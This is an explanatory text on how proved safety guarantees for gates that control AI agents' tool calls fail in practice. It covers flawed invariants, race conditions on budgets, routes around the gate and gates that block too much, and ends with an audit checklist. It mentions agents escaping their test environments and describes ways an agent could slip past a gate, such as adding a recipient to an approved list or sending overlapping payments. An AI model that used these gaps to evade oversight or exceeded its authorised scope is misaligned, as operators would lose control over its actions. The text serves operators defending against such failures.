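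Zhu and Wang tested their gate on 48 pairs of scripted tasks, each with a harmless version and one that drifts away from what the user authorised. The gate allowed no forbidden state and let all 48 harmless versions finish. For comparison, they built a strong baseline that checked the full history and every planned action against the same permitted sequences and forbidden states. It blocked every forbidden sequence but let through all the actions in 11 drifted cases, where the problem was an outdated approval, a resource outside the task's scope or a missing check on combined subgoals. A check on action sequences can therefore miss violations that depend on other parts of the state. Because scripts chose every action, the tests do not measure how often the gate would stop a real agent from changing its plan for a good reason.

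## How a proved guarantee fails in use, and how to notice

A proof about a gate covers only the runs in which the proof's premises are true. When a premise is false, the gate usually keeps approving and refusing calls as designed, so its logs look normal and an operator needs other ways to notice the false premise.

### An invariant that holds but allows the harm

The best-known example comes from military computing. In the Bell-LaPadula model of 1973, every file has a security level, such as Unclassified or Secret, and every user has a clearance. A state counts as secure if it meets three conditions:

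- Nobody has read access to a file above their clearance.
- Nobody can read a file and at the same time write to one at a lower level.
- A table of permissions allows every current access.

The model's "Basic Security Theorem" is the usual induction, with these conditions as the invariant.

McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, describes System Z, which satisfies the theorem but protects nothing. When a user asks for any access to any file, the system lowers every user and every file to the lowest level, adds the permission to the table and grants the access. Each resulting state is secure by the definition, because everyone and everything is at the same level. *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (McLean, 1985) proves the same theorem for a model with the second condition reversed, which lets users copy secrets into unclassified files. The induction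 works for almost any definition of "secure", so it is not evidence that the definition is good.

Bell (1988), one of the model's two creators, agreed in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* that System Z meets the definition, but replied that the model had never claimed to cover everything people mean by security. "Inductivity is not a justification, just a pleasant characteristic of properties," he wrote. To exclude System Z, a designer has to add a rule about changing levels, known as tranquility. Strong tranquility forbids any change, while weak tranquility allows changes only when an authorised user asks. Bell also gave a case where lowering every level is right. A computer that soldiers carry in the field may have to overwrite all its files before capture and then mark the empty files Unclassified.

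McLean had rejected tranquility as a defence of the original model because the model's text doesn't include it and one of the model's rules violates it. He concluded that no definition of security based only on secure states can work. This is right if the state contains only the current levels and accesses. If it also records who authorised each change, then "an authorised person approved every change so far" is a property of states and can serve as an inductive invariant. McLean's own repair forbids any single step from changing both levels and accesses. He admits that someone can still lower a file's level while nobody has it open, and the file can then be read in the next step.

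A complete ban on changing security levels is rarely practical. Anderson, Stajano and Lee explain in *Security Policies* that a process often starts at the lowest level and moves up as it reads more sensitive files, much as the office agent's context acquires a label.

The office agent could have the same flaw as System Z. Part of its invariant is that every labelled message went to someone who had approval at the time. Suppose the company adds a tool that puts new recipients on the approved list. The tool sends nothing, so it preserves the invariant and the proof still holds. But the agent can now add a competitor's address and then mail the contracts to it. The company can fix this by adding "a security officer authorised every entry on the list" to the invariant. The weakest guard for the new tool then requires the officer's authorisation.

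To find such flaws before deployment, an operator can describe an incident the company fears, write down the state it would leave behind, and check whether the invariant holds in that state. If it does, the invariant does not rule out the harm. Once the agent is running, the warning sign is a change to a label, list or limit shortly before a call that would not have been allowed without it.

### Calls that overlap

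The induction also assumes that the gate checks each call in the state where the call takes effect. If an agent makes several calls at once, the state can change between a call's check and its execution. Suppose the office agent has spent 460 of its 500 euros and proposes two payments of 30 euros at the same time. Both checks read 460, compute 490 and pass. Both payments then go out, bringing the total to 520.

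The gate's records may not show the excess. If each check saves its own running total, both save 490, and the gate would approve another payment of 10. Database researchers call this a lost update. If the gate instead stores each payment as a separate entry, both payments stay on record, but the entries still add up to 520.

The version with separate entries is closely related to write skew, which *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* defines. Two transactions read the same data and then change different parts of it, and together they break a rule that each obeyed. In one of the paper's examples, a set of tasks may take at most eight hours. Two transactions each find seven hours of tasks and add one more, which brings the total to nine. Snapshot isolation, a common database setting, doesn't prevent this because each transaction works from a copy of the data made when it started, and the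 database only stops two of them from changing the same entry.

Some rules hold under overlapping calls without any coordination. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, give an exact test for this. Two servers start from the same valid state, and each carries out operations checked only against its own copy. The operations are invariant confluent if merging the two results always gives a valid state. Bailis and colleagues prove that servers can keep every copy valid without coordinating, while still answering every request and eventually agreeing, if and only if the operations pass this test. The test is necessary because two valid runs might otherwise merge into an invalid state. Each server can check only its own run, which is valid, so it has to commit, and the merge then breaks the rule.

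The table applies their results to the office agent.

| Rule | Does it survive uncoordinated calls? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each payment is at most 50 | yes | one payment is enough to test it |
| Each payment has a different reference number | yes, if each server has its own range of numbers | the ranges never overlap |
| Payments total at most 500 | no | two payments can each fit but exceed the limit together |
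| At least one held backup remains | no | two calls can each delete a different one of the last two |

Many business rules need no coordination, including 10 of the 12 in TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier.

For a spending limit, the fix is to reserve the money before paying. The office agent's gate already records each payment before sending it, but it must also test the limit and raise S in one indivisible step. The first payment of 30 then raises S to 490, so the gate computes 520 for the second and refuses it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, distinguishes such a reservation from a preflight check, which tests the limit but sets nothing aside. The system releases a reservation if the operation definitely never started, and charges the maximum if the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement.

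Reservations also work when the exact cost is unknown. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, describes a method that reserves an upper estimate before each model call and refunds the unused part afterwards. The bound on spending holds only if the estimate is never too low and the provider respects the limit on output length.

Another option is to divide the budget, for example 300 euros for one agent and 200 for another. Each agent then needs to check only its own share, though one may run out while the other has money left. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, subtracts a child agent's allowance from its parent's. In an early version, a parent could increase its own allowance by giving a child a negative one, which the next version fixed.

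Overlapping operations can far exceed a shared limit. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a test in which 256 operations shared a budget with room for 50 transfers. Two setups without coordination let through about 80 transfers, while those with coordination let through exactly 50.

Ordinary testing can easily miss failures caused by a change between the check and the effect. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested guards on 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role, while another process changed the data. One guard checked the conditions first and wrote to the database in a separate step. When they forced a change between the two steps, 45.5% of the guard's decisions led to unsafe writes, the same as with no guard. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% did. An operator should therefore test a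 guard by pausing it between its check and the effect, and sending a conflicting call during the pause.

Putting the check in the same database command as the action may not be enough either. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, a command deleted a file only if no other job referred to it. When another job was adding a reference at the same moment, the command deleted the file in all 100 trials. The number of deletions fell to zero when both processes had to lock the file's record first.

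### Effects outside the gate or the model

The safety proof for the office agent holds only if every route around the gate is closed, and a designer may miss one. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments.

An action can also pass the gate even though its safety depends on a fact that the model omits. Zheng and colleagues gave one guard a list of conditions for each operation, and it allowed no unsafe writes when the conditions covered the dangers. They then added five dangers that the conditions did not cover, including an expired approval and a quota that another process had used up. The guard let the unsafe operation through in every trial. Cruder guards, which refuse an operation if the record has changed at all, stopped three of the five but missed the two in which the change was in another table.

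A gate may also rely on the agent for information without its designer realising. Some of Zheng and colleagues' guards compare a record's current version number with the number it had when the agent read it. When the guard took the earlier number from the agent's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the current version. No decisions led to unsafe writes when the guard got the earlier number from the software that had served the read.

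To notice effects outside the gate, an operator has to compare the gate's records with evidence that neither the gate nor the agent can write. For the office agent, that evidence is the bank's statement, the mail server's log and the storage provider's list of backups. Suppose the gate's total for the day is 480 euros and the statement shows 530. Either 50 euros left by another route, or a payment cost more than its contract allowed. The operator can also test for open routes by trying to reach the bank from the agent's container without going through the gate.

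Closing the route doesn't restore the guarantee by itself, because the induction has to start from a state that satisfies the invariant, and with 530 euros spent, the current state doesn't. The operator has to stop the agent, correct the records, and establish the start condition again before the next call. For the payments, that means waiting until the next day's budget begins. If the designer can't close the route, the model has to include it as an outside change, and the proof has to cover it.

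### When stopping does harm

Ray's theorem about which rules a gate can enforce assumes that refusal is neutral, but some tasks pass through states in which stopping is harmful. Suppose an agent has to move a shop's 8,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The shop is closed during the move and can reopen only when all the records are in one place. Moving a record in either direction takes one write, and the gate allows 5,000 writes.

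A gate that approves writes until the agent reaches its write limit stops the agent after 5,000 records, with the other 3,000 still in the old database. The gate has enforced the limit, but the shop stays closed because the agent can neither finish nor go back.

The invariant has to include a way out. Let m be the number of records in the new database and w the number of writes left. The new invariant is

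w ≥ m or w ≥ 8,000 − m,

so that there are always enough writes to undo the move or to finish it. The gate now approves the first 2,500 writes and refuses the next, which would leave 2,499 writes and 2,501 records to move back. Moving a record back lowers both m and w by one, so the gate always permits it. This works like the cart's stopping distance, with writes in place of track. A sensible gate would also compare 8,000 with 5,000 at the start and refuse to begin.

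*Bounded Loops* (2026) applies a similar idea to limits on an agent's work. It reserves r of a limit W for a summary or handover, leaving W − r for the task. If the agent were given extra time after W instead, W would not be the real limit. Without a handover, a long task may never finish, because each new run starts from the same point with the same budget.

*CoAgent* (2026) also keeps a task reversible, by recording how to undo each write before making it, for example by saving the configuration that the write replaces. *Atomix* (2026) lets a tool return before its effect becomes permanent, so a failure in a later step need not leave earlier effects behind. Steps that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, should come last, after everything that might fail.

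An operator can look for this problem by rehearsing the task in a test copy. If the task takes 20 calls, the operator runs it 20 times, refuses a different call each time, and inspects what is left. In live use, the operator inspects the runs that ended with a refusal or at a limit. Typical signs are records in two places, accounts that the agent disabled and never restored, and locks that nobody holds any more.

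### A gate that blocks nearly everything

A safety proof can't show that a gate is useless. Making a gate stricter only removes possible runs, so if every run was safe before, every remaining run is safe too. The existence condition doesn't rule out a useless gate if doing nothing is always permitted. Zhong and Zhu therefore treat staying safe forever and finishing a task within a fixed number of steps as separate guarantees, each with its own proof.

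Zheng and colleagues' main experiment shows how much gates with the same safety record can differ. It paired changes that made an operation unsafe with harmless changes, such as an update to an audit field.

| Guard refuses if | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that led to a refusal | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| never (no guard) | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
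| the record has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| a stated condition is no longer true | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The three guards look equally good if you read only the column of unsafe writes. The exact percentages depend on the mix of changes the experimenters chose. The guard in the last row is also the one that missed all five unlisted dangers, so its advantage depends on a complete list of conditions.

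Three measurements help expose an overly strict gate. The first is what Ray calls utility loss, the probability that the gate alters an action that complies with the policy. To measure it, someone has to label a sample of blocked and approved calls. The second is the share of tasks that the agent finishes without a violation, with and without the gate, as in the tests of Agent-C and Soteria. The third is the number of harmful actions the agent proposed during the test. If it proposed none, a record of zero violations gives no information about the gate.

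An operator may also notice the agent proposing the same call repeatedly. The wording of the refusal affects how often this happens. In cases where no retry could be safe, Zheng and colleagues found that the agent retried 48.2% of the time when it was told only that the version had changed and was given a possibly outdated copy of the data. It retried 1.6% of the time when it was told which condition had failed and the current value of that condition.

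The usual repair is to replace a crude guard with the weakest one that preserves the invariant, and to give the gate the information required to evaluate it.

### An audit list for a claimed guarantee

1. Ask for the invariant in one sentence. Evaluate it in the states that three feared incidents would leave behind. It should be false in all of them.
2. For every label, list and limit in the invariant, ask who can change it and which rule covers the change.
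3. Ask which assumptions the proof makes about the tools, and who checks them again when a tool changes.
4. Send two calls at once that are each within a limit but exceed it together. The gate should refuse one.
5. Match a week of the gate's approvals against records kept by the bank, the mail server or the storage provider. Every effect should have an approval, and every amount should agree.
6. Refuse each call of a typical task in turn, in a test copy, and look at what remains.
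7. Ask which of the reported results a gate that refuses everything would also achieve, and set those aside when judging whether the gate is useful.
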